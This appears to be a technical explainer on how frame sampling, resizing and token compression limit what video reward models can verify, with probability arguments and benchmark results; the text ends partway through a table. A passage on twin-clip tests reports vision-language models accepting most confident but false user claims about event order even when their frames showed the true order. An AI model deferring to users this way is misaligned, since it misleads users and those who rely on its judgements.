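# Frame sampling and keyframe selection for video reward models

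## From a video to the frames a judge reads

A video reward model, or judge, is a machine-learning model that scores or ranks text responses about a video. A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images and video), called the policy, writes one or more responses to a user's question about the video. The judge usually receives the question, the responses, and only a small set of still frames from the video. Its input omits what happened between those frames, so the choice of frames limits which statements about the video it can check.

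*VideoRewardBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists several uses for judges: filtering poor question-answer pairs out of training data, supplying the reward for reinforcement learning, picking the best of several candidate answers, and evaluating other models. A simple rule can often replace the judge when a question has a checkable answer, but no such rule exists for open-ended descriptions.

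In an invented example, a camera records ten minutes of a worker at a circular saw, and a policy describes the recording. It claims that the guard was closed before the saw started, that the worker knocked five times, and that the warning light never flashed. A good judge should prefer this description to a rival that gets those facts wrong, and mark it down if it gets them wrong itself.

Judges of this sort are easy to confuse with two related kinds of model. Reward models for generated video rate the clip itself, which is typically very short. Two of the models in *IsoVRBench* (2026) take 8 and 10 frames from a 5.1-second clip, or roughly one every half second. Text-only judges receive no frames at all. The one in *EG-VQA* (2026) compares an answer with a reference answer and with metadata about the video, and gives 1, 0.5 or 0 as a training reward. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026)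 also uses a text-only judge, to sort responses about partly hidden evidence. A text-only judge works when somebody has already written down what the video contains, which nobody has done for the workshop video.

### Kinds of judge

A pointwise judge scores one response at a time, while a pairwise judge picks the better of two. A discriminative judge outputs a number, using a small scoring layer in place of the language model's usual next-word prediction layer. A generative judge writes its verdict as text, often after some reasoning. Zhang and colleagues add a semi-scalar kind, which writes a critique and then turns it into a number.

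Developers usually train a discriminative judge on pairs in which one response carries the label "better". If the judge gives the better response the score $r_c$ and the worse one $r_r$, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the better response pulls ahead. Only the difference matters, so the scores have no natural zero.

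The format affects both the amount of computation and the accuracy. A conventional discriminative judge processes the whole video again for every response it scores. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead puts all the responses in one sequence after a single copy of the video, which cut computation by up to a factor of four with four responses. Pairwise judges allow direct comparison but can have position bias, a tendency to favour a response because it comes first or second. In *WorldReasonBench* (2026), which tests judges of generated videos, the best pairwise judge agreed with human preferences on 74.35% of pairs, excluding ties. This was higher than any pointwise variant, though the pointwise scores were better calibrated for individual videos.

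Pointwise scores from a generative model are also often tied if the model just writes a digit. Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, gave tied scores to 47% to 54% of the pairs in a sample from *IsoVRBench*. Averaging the ten possible digits, weighted by their probabilities, reduced ties to below 1%.

### Decoding, choosing and resizing frames

A video file holds compressed data, so software first decodes it into individual frames. At 30 frames per second, the workshop video yields 18,000 frames, and the software must then select which ones to give the judge.

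The default is uniform sampling, which takes frames at equal intervals regardless of the question. *Frame Sampling Strategies Matter* (2025) describes the common version: a fixed rate such as two frames per second, a maximum number of frames to limit computation, and a minimum for very short videos. An older version of the loading code for Alibaba's Qwen models multiplies the video's duration by the desired rate, clips the result to between 4 and 768 frames, rounds it to an even number, and spaces the frames evenly from the start of the file to the end. A question about the guard and a question about the warning light therefore get the same frames, and the judge sees nothing that happens between those frames.

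Query-aware keyframe selection acts at the same step, but it needs a text query. A scoring model rates frames or segments by their relevance to the query, and the selector keeps the best, often with a rule that spreads them over time. *SAVE* (2026), a video question-answering method, uses a model to score segments of the video against the question, then samples new evenly spaced frames from one segment and has the model score its parts. The prompt calls this model a "reward model", but it rates segments, not responses. The model receives only the first and last frame of each segment, and the prompt includes a hint to imagine what might lie between them. A segment can therefore score low because its two end frames look dull, even if the deciding moment is in its middle. Selection can also let in useless frames. The judge's prompt in *PlaylistEval* (2026) includes a warning that some of the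 retrieved segments may be irrelevant.

Next the software shrinks the frames. Alibaba's older code limits the total number of pixels for the video, so using more frames can lower the resolution of each one. By default, each frame can keep an area of about 776 by 776 pixels if there are no more than 64 frames. With more frames the limit falls, down to about 325 by 325 for the longest inputs. This matters for small objects. If the warning light is 20 pixels wide in a full high-definition frame, it will be about 6 pixels wide when the frame is shrunk to the area of a 448 by 448 image.

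### From frames to tokens

A vision encoder, the part of the model that processes images, turns the frames into visual tokens, which the language model reads alongside words. The details here follow Qwen3-VL because the two judges discussed below build on it. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model compresses each 2 by 2 block of encoder features into one token, so each token covers 32 by 32 pixels. *Command Line Parameters*, the manual for the widely used training framework Swift, gives the same conversion. The 6-pixel warning light fills only a small part of the area that one token covers.

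The encoder also works on frames in pairs. *TimeLens* (2025), a study of models that locate moments in video, describes how the earlier Qwen2.5-VL merges every two consecutive frames at the encoder's first stage, and Qwen3-VL does the same. Qwen3-VL then puts a timestamp, as ordinary text, before each merged pair. Sharing a timestamp hardly matters when sampled frames are half a second apart, but when they are many seconds apart, two quite different moments get the same timestamp.

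Token compression prunes or merges tokens after encoding, so that each frame takes up less of the context (the total length of input the language model can process). Spatial pooling merges neighbouring tokens within a frame, spatiotemporal pooling also merges across frames, and another method merges the most similar tokens. In one of the settings that *VidToC* (2026) compares, a token pooled across several frames takes the position of the first frame in its window, so an event in the last frame is given that position too. Compression can therefore lose the detail or timing that a claim depends on, even when the frame stays in the input.

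Finally, the visual tokens have to fit into the context with the question, the responses and, for a generative judge, the judge's reasoning. If the total is too long, Swift cuts from the left by default. According to the manual, this can remove visual tokens and crash the model. The alternative setting drops the whole example.

Encoders now use far fewer tokens per frame. *B-VLLM* (2024) reports that models of its time typically used 256 or 576 tokens per frame, so 32 frames took 8,192 or 18,432 tokens. A Qwen3-VL judge can now fit 180 frames into 18,432 tokens.

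### VideoDRM and VideoGRM

In *Video Understanding Reward Modeling*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained two judges for responses about video. VideoDRM is discriminative and pointwise. VideoGRM is generative and pairwise, so it writes out its reasoning and then names the better response. During training, it received a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 otherwise. Both start from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, with the vision encoder left unchanged. The training data combine about 35,000 pairs of responses about videos with 210,000 pairs about still images.

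Both judges were trained on videos sampled uniformly at 2 frames per second, with at most 180 frames, 448 by 448 pixels per frame, and about 32,000 tokens in total. A 448 by 448 image becomes 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. Each pair of frames uses as many tokens as one image, so 180 frames use 90 × 196 = 17,640 tokens, slightly more than half of the total allowed. Qwen3-VL accepts up to 256,000 tokens, so the 180-frame cap reflects a choice about training cost more than a hard limit of the model.

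The number of frames a model gets for one video is its frame budget. Dividing the length of the video by the budget gives the frame spacing, the time between neighbouring frames. For a video of $T$ seconds these settings give a spacing of

$$\max\left(0.5,\ \frac{T}{180}\right)\ \text{seconds}.$$

The judge gets a frame every half second from videos up to 90 seconds long. Longer videos reach the frame cap, so their frames are spaced further apart. The table compares this with two of the settings Wei and colleagues used to evaluate other judges. Most open models could receive up to 240 frames, but GPT-5.2, a commercial model from OpenAI, received at most 16.

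| Video length | Training of VideoDRM and VideoGRM (up to 180 frames) | Evaluation of most open models (up to 240 frames) | Evaluation of GPT-5.2 (16 frames) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 5.6 s |
| 5 minutes | 1.7 s | 1.25 s | 19 s |
| 10 minutes | 3.3 s | 2.5 s | 37.5 s |
| 1 hour | 20 s | 15 s | 225 s |

"Two frames per second" therefore describes the input accurately only for short videos. The workshop video is actually sampled at 0.3 frames per second.

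### The VURB benchmark

To test such judges, Wei and colleagues built the Video Understanding Reward Bench (VURB). They took questions with known answers from eight existing video benchmarks and had five models answer them with written reasoning. A small language model compared each final answer with the known one. They discarded questions on which every response was right or every response was wrong, then paired a correct response ("chosen") with an incorrect one ("rejected"). The two had to be within 25% of each other in length, so that a judge could not do well just by preferring long answers. Three annotators then removed pairs where the reasoning and final answer conflicted, which reduced the set from 2,450 pairs to 2,100.

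The main measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the response labelled better. Pairwise judges voted eight times on each pair, with the order of the responses shuffled, and had to pick the better response more than four times to be correct.

| Judge | Format | General video | Reasoning | Long video | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoDRM | pointwise | 65.6% | 62.8% | 62.2% | 63.8% |
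| GPT-5.2 | pairwise | 62.6% | 63.1% | 63.0% | 62.9% |
| Seed1.6-VL-Thinking | pairwise | 61.6% | 60.3% | 69.0% | 62.6% |
| VideoGRM | pairwise | 54.7% | 62.0% | 61.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct (the starting model) | pairwise | 51.3% | 51.0% | 57.1% | 52.4% |

A four-four split counts as an error, so a pairwise judge that tossed a coin on every vote would score about 36%, while a random pointwise judge would score 50%. VideoDRM's 0.9-point lead over GPT-5.2 is therefore hard to take seriously as a ranking, and sampling error on 2,100 pairs is also about one point for each judge. The tie rule also inflates VideoDRM's 11.4-point gain over its starting model, because Wei and colleagues measured the starting model in the pairwise format. VideoGRM's 6.9-point gain is a like-for-like comparison.

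The claim that the two judges are state of the art is also out of date. On VideoRewardBench, an earlier benchmark, they average 63.3% and 63.9% across categories, while Yang and colleagues report 66.3% for their own judge and 68.2% for GPT-5.

The judges do seem useful in practice. On Video-Holmes, a set of hard questions about videos, using VideoDRM to pick among eight candidate answers raised accuracy from 44.67% to 63.51%, and VideoGRM raised it to 54.79%. (These figures leave out questions where all the candidates were right or all were wrong, since no choice could change the result.)

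GPT-5.2 scored 63.0% on long videos with 16 frames, so many of these pairs probably don't depend on a brief moment. A scene that lasts for minutes, or a slip in the written reasoning, may be enough to tell the responses apart. Nearly half of VURB's 440 videos also last a minute or less, and only 68 run past five minutes. The labels follow the final answer, with no separate check of each statement in the response. A good VURB score is therefore decent evidence that a judge can find the better answer overall, but weak evidence that it can verify a particular claim about a ten-minute video.

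### What the three workshop claims need

In the example, the guard comes down about two seconds before the blade starts to turn, the knocking lasts two and a half seconds, and any flash of the warning light lasts half a second.

"The guard was closed before the saw started" is a temporal claim, a claim about the order, direction or timing of events. It is specifically an order claim because it is about which event came first. To confirm it, a judge needs a frame from before the first start with the guard down and the blade still, and enough frames after that to rule out that someone lifted the guard again. A single frame with the guard up and the blade turning would refute it. The frames must also be in a known order. A still image does not always show whether the blade is turning, so the judge may have to rely on motion blur or flying sawdust.

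"The worker knocked five times" is a count claim, a statement of how many times something happened. A judge that receives only frames can't use sound to count the knocks, so it needs at least one frame of the hand striking and one of the hand raised for each knock to tell them apart. Five knocks in two and a half seconds require at least ten well-placed frames, or four per second, which is twice the nominal rate of VideoDRM and VideoGRM. The judge also needs frames from the rest of the video, in case the worker knocked again later.

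"The warning light never flashed" is a rare-event claim, meaning a claim that something brief and infrequent did or did not happen. One frame with the light on refutes it. Confirming it is much harder, because the frames have to cover all ten minutes with no gap long enough for a flash to occur unseen. An event's coverage ratio is its duration divided by the frame spacing, and when the ratio is below 1, the event can fall between two frames. A half-second flash in this video has a coverage ratio of 0.15 at 180 frames, so a judge could see a dark warning light in every frame and still be wrong to accept the claim.

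## What a given set of frames can settle

With uniform sampling, it is a matter of luck whether a frame lands in a particular event, and simple arithmetic gives the odds.

### The chance that a frame lands in an event

For an event of $d$ seconds in a video of $L$ seconds, a budget of $k$ frames gives a coverage ratio of

$$\rho = \frac{dk}{L}.$$

Suppose the event begins at a random moment. The wait until the next sampled frame is then equally likely to take any value between zero and the frame spacing. The event receives a frame if that wait is shorter than $d$. Leaving aside the edges of the video, this gives

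$$P(\text{at least one frame}) = \min(1, \rho).$$

Take the ten-minute workshop video with 64 frames. This is a realistic budget: *Tempo-Zero* (2026), a method that trains vision-language models on simulated videos, has the same cap. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every event last one second. Events this short are easy to find. In a benchmark about brief events, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Moment-Video*, timed 609 events that decided an answer, and 87.7% of them lasted a second or less. (They picked questions for this property, so the figure doesn't mean that most questions about videos are like this.)

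The frames are 9.4 seconds apart, and the coverage ratio is 0.107. A claim about order involves two events, and if their positions are independent, the probability that both receive a frame is $0.107^2$, or 1.1%. For five independent knocks, the probability that all five receive a frame is $0.107^5$, about one in 72,000. The table repeats the calculation for 180 frames, the cap for VideoDRM and VideoGRM.

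| One-second events in a 10-minute video | 64 frames | 180 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Frame spacing | 9.4 s | 3.3 s |
| Coverage ratio | 0.107 | 0.30 |
| A frame lands in one event | 10.7% | 30% |
| Frames land in both of two events | 1.1% | 9% |
| Frames land in all of five events | 0.001% | 0.24% |

A fixed number of frames is much more likely to miss a short event in a longer video. Videos in the *VideoOdyssey* (2026) benchmark average 109 minutes, so sampling 64, 128 or 256 frames gives one frame every 102, 51 or 26 seconds. A one-second event then has about a 1%, 2% or 4% chance of appearing in a sampled frame.

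The sampler in that benchmark also picks the same frames every time for a given video and budget, which is normal for uniform sampling. Asking a pairwise judge again, for example to collect eight votes, therefore doesn't help it detect events that those frames don't show.

With annotated event times, researchers can measure these chances instead of assuming random placement. *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding* (2026) defines event recall as the share of events that receive at least one frame, and complete coverage as the share of videos in which every annotated event receives at least one. Event recall corresponds to the single-event row of the table, and complete coverage corresponds to the rows for several events.

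### How little a dark warning light proves

The claim that the warning light never flashed needs a different calculation, because the evidence for it is an absence. Suppose a judge begins by thinking it equally likely that the light flashed once, for one second, and that it never flashed. If it did flash, 64 frames miss the flash with probability 0.893. If it didn't, the frames certainly show no flash. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a flash after seeing none is

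$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.893}{0.5 \times 0.893 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.47.$$

If the warning light is dark in all 64 sampled frames, the probability of a one-second flash falls from 50% to about 47%. With 180 frames, it falls to 41%. For the half-second flash in the original example, the figures are 49% and 46%. Lowering the probability of a one-second flash to 5% would take about 570 frames, nearly one for every second of the video.

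The claim that the light never flashed is easier to support when the alternative is many flashes. If the light had flashed ten times at unrelated moments, 64 frames would miss all ten only 32% of the time, and finding the light dark in every frame would lower the probability that it flashed ten times to 24%.

People also need to see more of a video to rule out other actions than to confirm one. *EgoSchema* (2023), a benchmark of questions about long videos, defines a "temporal certificate" as the smallest set of subclips that would convince a human verifier that a label is correct. A fraction of a second is enough to confirm that a ten-second clip shows skiing. If the verifier also has to be sure that none of 399 other actions occurs, the certificate is the whole clip.

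### Where independence fails

Multiplying the chances is correct only if the events' positions relative to the sampled frames are unrelated. Evenly spaced frames often create a relation. Take two events of equal length $d$, no longer than half the frame spacing $\Delta$, and let $\delta$ be the difference between their separation and the nearest whole number of spacings. The chance that both receive a frame is

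$$\frac{\max(0,\ d - \delta)}{\Delta}.$$

If the events lie exactly a whole number of spacings apart, then $\delta = 0$ and the chance is $\rho$, because the frames catch both events or neither. If $\delta$ is larger than $d$, the frames can never catch both. The formula averages to $\rho^2$ over all separations, so the calculation that assumes independence works reasonably well across a large collection of videos but can be badly wrong for any one video.

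It is badly wrong about the workshop. The five knocks take two and a half seconds, less than the gap between frames at either budget, so at most one frame can fall within the burst and the chance of catching all five is zero. Similarly, the saw blade starts about two seconds after the guard comes down, so frames 9.4 seconds apart cannot catch both movements.

### Sufficient evidence without a frame in the event

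The judge may still be able to settle the order claim, because the guard stays down once lowered and the blade keeps turning once started. This requires one frame from the two seconds between those events, showing the guard down and the blade not yet turning. The chance of getting one is 21% with 64 frames and 60% with 180, compared with 1.1% and 9% in the table. The same approach doesn't work for the knocks, because they leave no lasting change that a later frame could show.

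If no frame falls within those two seconds, one frame shows the guard up and the blade still, and the next shows the guard down and the blade turning. A careful human could tell that both changes happened but not which came first.

*EvOrderBench* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built around this situation. It has 579 questions about which of two actions came first, mostly from recordings of people handling everyday objects. Each question comes with several sets of four or six frames, and some sets include the frames that resolve the order. Of the 1,127 sets that did not establish the order, 610 still established that both actions had happened.

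One kind of set usually had two frames near each end of the recording and none in between. Actions such as lifting or touching, which rarely leave a lasting change, could not be established from these sets in 87% of cases, compared with 14% to 25% for the other kinds of action. An action that leaves a lasting change can therefore usually be established even when no frame shows it happening. The labels depend on the assumption that a state persists between frames unless some frame shows otherwise. This assumption matters for safety claims, since a worker could lift the guard and lower it again between two frames.

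Counting shows a similar divide between lasting changes and brief ones. *The Low-Frequency Trap* (Baskar, Cai et al., 2026) tested whether Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash could count events in 24-second animations sampled at about one frame per second. When each event changed the display to a new lasting state, the model reliably counted up to twelve events (right on at least eight of ten videos), as long as they came no more than once a second. When each event was a blink, it was not reliable at any count above zero. The two kinds of animation also looked different, so persistence may not explain the whole gap.

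Whether frames are sufficient also depends on the question. In *VirtueBench* (2026), human annotators judged the same question at several frame-sampling levels, and in some cases the frames needed to answer it were missing. The same 64 frames of the workshop could show whether the worker wore gloves but be useless for counting knocks.

### Twin clips with the events swapped

These calculations show when the evidence is present, but not how a model uses it. One way to test this is to give the model a claim and see whether it agrees. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) paired videos with false claims from a supposed expert, including claims that swapped the order of events, and models often agreed. Such a test also needs true claims, because otherwise a model that rejected every claim would get a perfect score.

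Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested true and false claims together in *Caved or Convinced*. They inserted short clips of two different actions into two fixed slots of an unrelated background video, then made a second version with the actions swapped. The same claim about which action came first is true of one version and false of the other, so nobody has to label anything.

They also shifted the sampling times without changing the number of frames. At some offsets a frame landed in each action, and at others every frame showed only background. The frames caught both actions or neither because the time slots for the two actions were a whole number of frame spacings apart. The actions lasted 1.8 to 4.5 seconds and the frames were 5 to 11 seconds apart. Each action was shorter than 70% of the spacing.

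The study used 500 test videos for each of six frame budgets from 8 to 64, with 16 as the main setting. It tested nine open vision-language models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, all of them question-answering models rather than judges. Each model answered the order question once without a user claim and once with a confident one. Cao and colleagues read the answer from the probabilities of the two option letters, averaged over both ways of assigning the letters. They withheld frame timestamps in the main runs.

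Their main measure is informedness, or Youden's $J$:

$$J = C - S,$$

where $C$ is the rate at which the model accepts true claims and $S$ the rate at which it accepts false ones. A model that accepts everything gets 0, and so does one that rejects everything. A perfect model gets 1.

### Why identical frames give zero informedness

Take a pair of twins and an offset at which no frame lands in either slot. Call the sampled frames $F$, including any timestamps. The twins differ only inside the slots, so both yield the same $F$. The model's answer depends on $F$, the question $Q$ and the claim $c$, all of which are the same for both twins. Therefore

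$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{claim true}) = P(\text{accept} \mid F, Q, c) = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{claim false}).$$

Averaging over all the pairs gives $C = S$, so $J = 0$. This holds for every model, however capable, including models that answer partly at random.

The proof holds only if the model has no other information about the video, such as a soundtrack or transcript. The twins must also match everywhere outside the slots, so the proof fails for events that leave visible traces, as the guard does. Finally, every true claim must have a false counterpart in the same words.

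If the sampled frames catch exactly one action, the twins give different frames, because each twin has a different action in that slot. Cao and colleagues are therefore too loose in assuming that the twins give identical frames whenever at least one action is missing from the sample. This doesn't affect their main experiment, because the spacing of the slots rules the case out.

Cao and colleagues tested the excluded case separately by replacing one action's frames with background. Without a claim, LLaVA-OneVision had an informedness of 0.50 when only the earlier action was visible and −0.44 when only the later one was. No model's average over the two cases exceeded 0.05. They attribute the pattern to the position of the visible action in the sample. A simpler explanation is that the model tends to say the visible action came first, which is right when the earlier action is visible and wrong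 when the later one is. Feng and colleagues found this tendency in many of the models they tested.

The proof also limits how well a judge can do on the warning light. If two recordings are identical except that one contains a single flash, their sampled frames differ only when a frame lands in the flash. This happens with probability $\rho$, so informedness can't exceed $\rho$. For a one-second flash, $\rho$ is 0.107 with 64 frames and 0.30 with 180. The best possible judge accepts "never flashed" unless it sees a flash. It accepts every true claim, but with 64 frames it also accepts 89% of the false ones.

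A pairwise judge has a similar limit. If it has to choose between "the light flashed once" and "the light never flashed" on such twins, its accuracy can reach at most $(1+\rho)/2$, or 55% with 64 frames and 65% with 180. More frames or better-placed frames can raise that limit, but better training can't.

Instructions can only change which mistakes the judge makes. *PlaylistEval* tells judges to treat an assertion as unsupported if the frames do not show it. This sensibly guards against invented details, but a judge that follows it will also reject a true report of a flash that fell between two frames.

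Outside such matched pairs, informedness can be above zero even when the frames are insufficient. A judge might accept that the guard was closed first because workers usually close it first. The frames can also contain hints. Feng and colleagues tested models on frame sets that did not establish the order. When a model chose the same action regardless of how the options were labelled, its choice matched the true order 58% to 84% of the time, depending on the model, while choices made from the descriptions alone were close to chance. Correct guesses like these would earn credit on an ordinary benchmark, even though the frames don't prove them right.

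### What the models did when both events were visible

The zero in the missed-event condition follows from the proof, so the experiment's empirical findings come from the offsets at which the frames caught both actions. The table gives the results at 16 frames. The second column shows the model's informedness without a claim, where 0 means chance. The last column shows the acceptance rate when the frames caught neither action, which is the same for true and false claims.

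| Model | Informedness, no claim | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Informedness with claim | Claims accepted, neither action visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 0.52 | 26% | 77% | 0.51 | 59% |
| Molmo2-8B | 0.65 | 87% | 99% | 0.12 | 96% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.46 | 82% | 95% | 0.12 | 92% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 0.56 | 95% | 99% | 0.05 | 98% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.51 | 93% | 98% | 0.05 | 95% |
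| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.04 | 93% | 95% | 0.02 | 92% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.02 | 97% | 97% | 0.00 | 97% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 0.00 | 84% | 84% | 0.00 | 83% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B-DPO | 0.00 | 88% | 88% | 0.00 | 87% |

Five models could read the order when the user made no claim, but four of them still accepted 82% to 95% of false claims. Molmo2 read the order most accurately, at about 83%, but accepted 87% of false claims. The exception was InternVL3, whose informedness barely changed when the user made a claim.

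Cao and colleagues distinguish availability (whether the model received the evidence) from weighting (how much it relied on that evidence over the user's claim). Molmo2's errors are mostly failures of weighting. Training a model to rely less on users' claims might reduce these errors, but it can't help when the frames showing the evidence are missing, and it would probably make the model reject more true claims.

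Replacing the action frames with background reduced informedness to zero, but this was inevitable because it makes the twins identical again. Replacing the same number of other frames left informedness roughly unchanged, which is more useful evidence that the action frames were responsible.

Timestamps helped some models but not others. With timestamps, InternVL3.5's informedness without a claim rose from 0.46 to 0.73. When both actions were missing, informedness stayed at zero, because a timestamp on a background frame gives no information about an action the frames don't show.

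Including an event in the sampled frames isn't always enough, even for a model that can read their order. Cao and colleagues also lengthened the videos while keeping the frame spacing fixed, so the two action frames became a smaller share of the input. LLaVA-OneVision's informedness without a claim fell from 0.51 at 16 frames to 0.05 at 24. The scores for LLaVA-Video and Molmo2 fell much less.

These results are a reason for caution about judges, but they don't measure how a judge would behave, since a judge doesn't normally have a confident user pressing it to agree. With a milder claim, informedness rose slightly for three of the four deferential models but stayed at 0.15 or below for all four.

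Qwen3-VL-8B, the starting model for VideoDRM and VideoGRM, performed at chance in this experiment at every frame budget, but it answered 80.9% of order questions correctly in *EvOrderBench* when the frames established the order. The two tests differ in many ways, including the kind of action and the number of frames. Feng and colleagues also passed the frames as separate images, which may avoid the merging of neighbouring frames that Qwen3-VL applies to video. Neither study tested which difference explains the gap in accuracy, so these results don't establish whether a judge built on this model can read order from a given input format.

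### Evidence that models receive but do not use

To reach a correct verdict from the video, a model needs sufficient frames and has to use them. A frame from inside the event often helps, but it guarantees neither. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) found that a model can detect that its frames contain the evidence and still answer wrongly. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of question-answering models, mainly Qwen3-VL-8B, to predict whether the frames covered the evidence for the question. Among questions the model answered wrongly, the classifier ranked an input with the evidence above one without it about 72% of the time, where 50% is chance.

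Strong models also make mistakes when they are given the evidence they need. In *NexSight* (2026), a benchmark of detailed tasks on long videos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got only 79% of 310 tasks right when it received the known evidence images directly. Liu and colleagues likewise report errors on frames that human reviewers judged sufficient.

Baskar and colleagues tested counting by giving Gemini 3.6 Flash three frames around every bounce of a ball, so it no longer had to find the bounces. Its accuracy rose from 19.6% to 68.6%. It was nearly perfect up to five bounces, but its accuracy fell to 57% at eight and almost zero at ten or more. Even these results may overstate its ability to count bounces, because it could have counted the groups of frames instead. Five knocks would fall within the range it handled well, but only if something had already found all five.

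Masking frames can show whether a model depends on them. *Accuracy Is Not Evidence* (2026) did this with models that locate events in a video. For one Qwen model, masking the frames of the event cut the share of acceptable answers from 52% to 9%, while masking the same number of frames elsewhere left accuracy unchanged. If masking the deciding frames didn't change a judge's scores, the judge would be relying on something else, such as the style of the response or what usually happens in workshops.

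*When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026) provides the closest evidence on judges. It tested four models as verifiers on stylised keyframes. Without written reasoning, the models succeeded on only 10% to 12.5% of pairs when a correct list of events replaced the frames. All four succeeded on every pair when they instead received the correct sequence of states that those events produced, so they had failed to work out the states from the events. In the workshop, a judge with this weakness could know every time the guard moved and still be wrong about whether it was closed when the saw started. Written reasoning helped, but unevenly. One model then lost most of its remaining accuracy in updating states, while another lost about 21 points in reading the frames.

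## Uniform sampling: setting the frame count and frame rate

Uniform sampling can fix either the number of frames or the frame rate. With a fixed number, every video takes about the same compute to judge, but the frames are further apart in longer videos. A fixed rate keeps the spacing constant, so longer videos take more compute. The usual compromise is to fix the rate but cap the number of frames. Videos longer than the cap divided by the rate are then sampled with a fixed number of frames. At 8 frames per second with a cap of 128 frames, this applies to videos longer than 16 seconds.

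A low frame rate can leave most of the frame budget unused on a short video. At one frame per second with a cap of 64 frames, an eight-second clip yields only eight. If compute is not the limit, short videos may as well be sampled at a higher rate.

### What even spacing gives a judge

Evenly spaced frames don't depend on the question or the responses, so a judge compares two responses against the same evidence. If only one response mentions a warning light, the judge still receives the same frames. Software can also decode the video once and reuse the frames for every question about it.

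Even spacing also limits how long an event the judge can miss, because no event longer than the frame spacing can fall between two frames. In the workshop video, if the warning light is visible and dark in all 180 frames, no flash lasted longer than 3.3 seconds. A selector that picked 180 frames for relevance might have left a gap of several minutes, and you would have to check the timestamps to know how long a flash it could have missed.

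Uniform sampling gives an idle workbench as many frames per minute as a saw in use. The gaps become far too long in very long footage, where 180 frames spread over 100 hours are 33 minutes apart. Regular spacing can also match the timing of a repeated action, so that every frame shows the action at the same point. Taking a random moment from each interval avoids this, but then the gap between neighbouring frames can reach almost twice the average, and two runs may give different verdicts unless the software fixes the random seed.

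### Judges given 1 to 64 frames

Zhang and colleagues measured how the frame budget affects judges of text responses. Their benchmark, VideoRewardBench, has 1,563 pairs of responses about 1,482 videos, none longer than ten minutes. It covers long descriptions, short answers, specialist knowledge, reasoning and safety. Each short-answer pair contains the correct option and a wrong one. For knowledge and reasoning, one model wrote both responses, and only one response reached the right answer. Annotators discarded the pair if the reasoning behind the right answer had a serious flaw. For short answers, knowledge and reasoning, Zhang and colleagues also dropped questions that a strong model could answer without the video, so the frames should matter more here than in ordinary question sets.

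In the original 2025 scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among 28 judges with 63.6%, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 63.2% and LLaVA-Critic-72B, an open model trained to assess responses, at 63.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average across the five categories was 64.4%, about four points below GPT-5's later score.

Zhang and colleagues tested six of the judges with between 1 and 64 frames. LLaVA-Critic-72B rose from 52.0%, just above chance, to 63.0%. Two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a general model not trained as a judge, improved less. The discriminative judge Skywork-VL Reward fluctuated at low frame counts and then settled. The semi-scalar judge MM-RLHF-Reward dipped slightly and then stayed flat.

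LLaVA-Critic's 11-point gain is too large to be noise, since the sampling error on 1,563 pairs is a little over one point, but it is modest for 64 times as many frames. About 60% of the videos last a minute or less, so 64 frames show them at more than one frame per second, yet the judge was still wrong on over a third of all pairs. Many of the remaining errors probably come from how judges use the frames. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy rose by 10.6 points when it took a majority vote over nine sampled verdicts instead of using one, even though voting adds no visual evidence.

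Qwen2.5-VL-72B did worse on the safety pairs when it saw more frames, losing 6 points between 2 and 64 frames, or about 21 of the 351 pairs. These pairs involve harmless-sounding questions about unsafe videos, and the better response avoids giving harmful content. The model's safety score in the main results was already below chance, at 44.7%, while the 7-billion-parameter version scored 80.1%. Judges trained to assess responses got better at safety as the frame count rose, so the drop looks more like a weakness of this model than a general effect of extra frames.

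VideoRewardBench's categories don't separate claims about order, counts and rare events, so the test shows that frames matter for some judges but not which claims benefit from them.

### Brief events at different frame rates

The best evidence on brief events comes from question-answering models. Liu and colleagues wrote Moment-Video's 1,000 questions, one per video, so that each answer depends on a short event. The median video lasts eight seconds. In the 300 questions for which they timed events, the median event lasted just over half a second.

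The questions cover four tasks: noticing that something happened, counting, describing an action, and reasoning about its consequences. Most are open-ended, and a text-only judge compares each response with a reference answer. A multiple-choice question counts as correct only if the model picks the right option under every ordering Liu and colleagues tried, so guessing adds almost nothing to the score.

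ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro scored highest of 34 models, at 39.6%. People scored 84.3% on a sample of the questions. Counting was the hardest task for the models. Seed-2.0-Pro got 31.1% of counting questions right and between 42% and 50% on each of the other tasks. People scored 82.4% on counting, close to their overall score.

Seed-2.0-Pro's lead depended on how ByteDance's own software processed the video. When Liu and colleagues instead supplied one frame per second, up to 64 frames, its score fell to 24.0%. The smaller Seed-2.0-Lite rose from 31.3% to 33.1% and overtook it. Rankings of judges also depend on sampling if each judge gets its video through a different sampler.

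Four models also took the test at several frame rates. All figures below are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Frames per second | Noticing | Counting | Describing | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 32.6 | 19.7 | 33.4 | 34.1 | 26.9 |
| | 5 | 42.2 | 30.1 | 48.1 | 42.4 | 38.3 |
| | 16 | 40.0 | 28.0 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 36.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 41.5 | 18.4 | 31.8 | 32.9 | 26.9 |
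| | 5 | 34.1 | 27.8 | 49.4 | 38.8 | 36.2 |
| | 16 | 39.3 | 25.4 | 46.4 | 38.8 | 34.9 |
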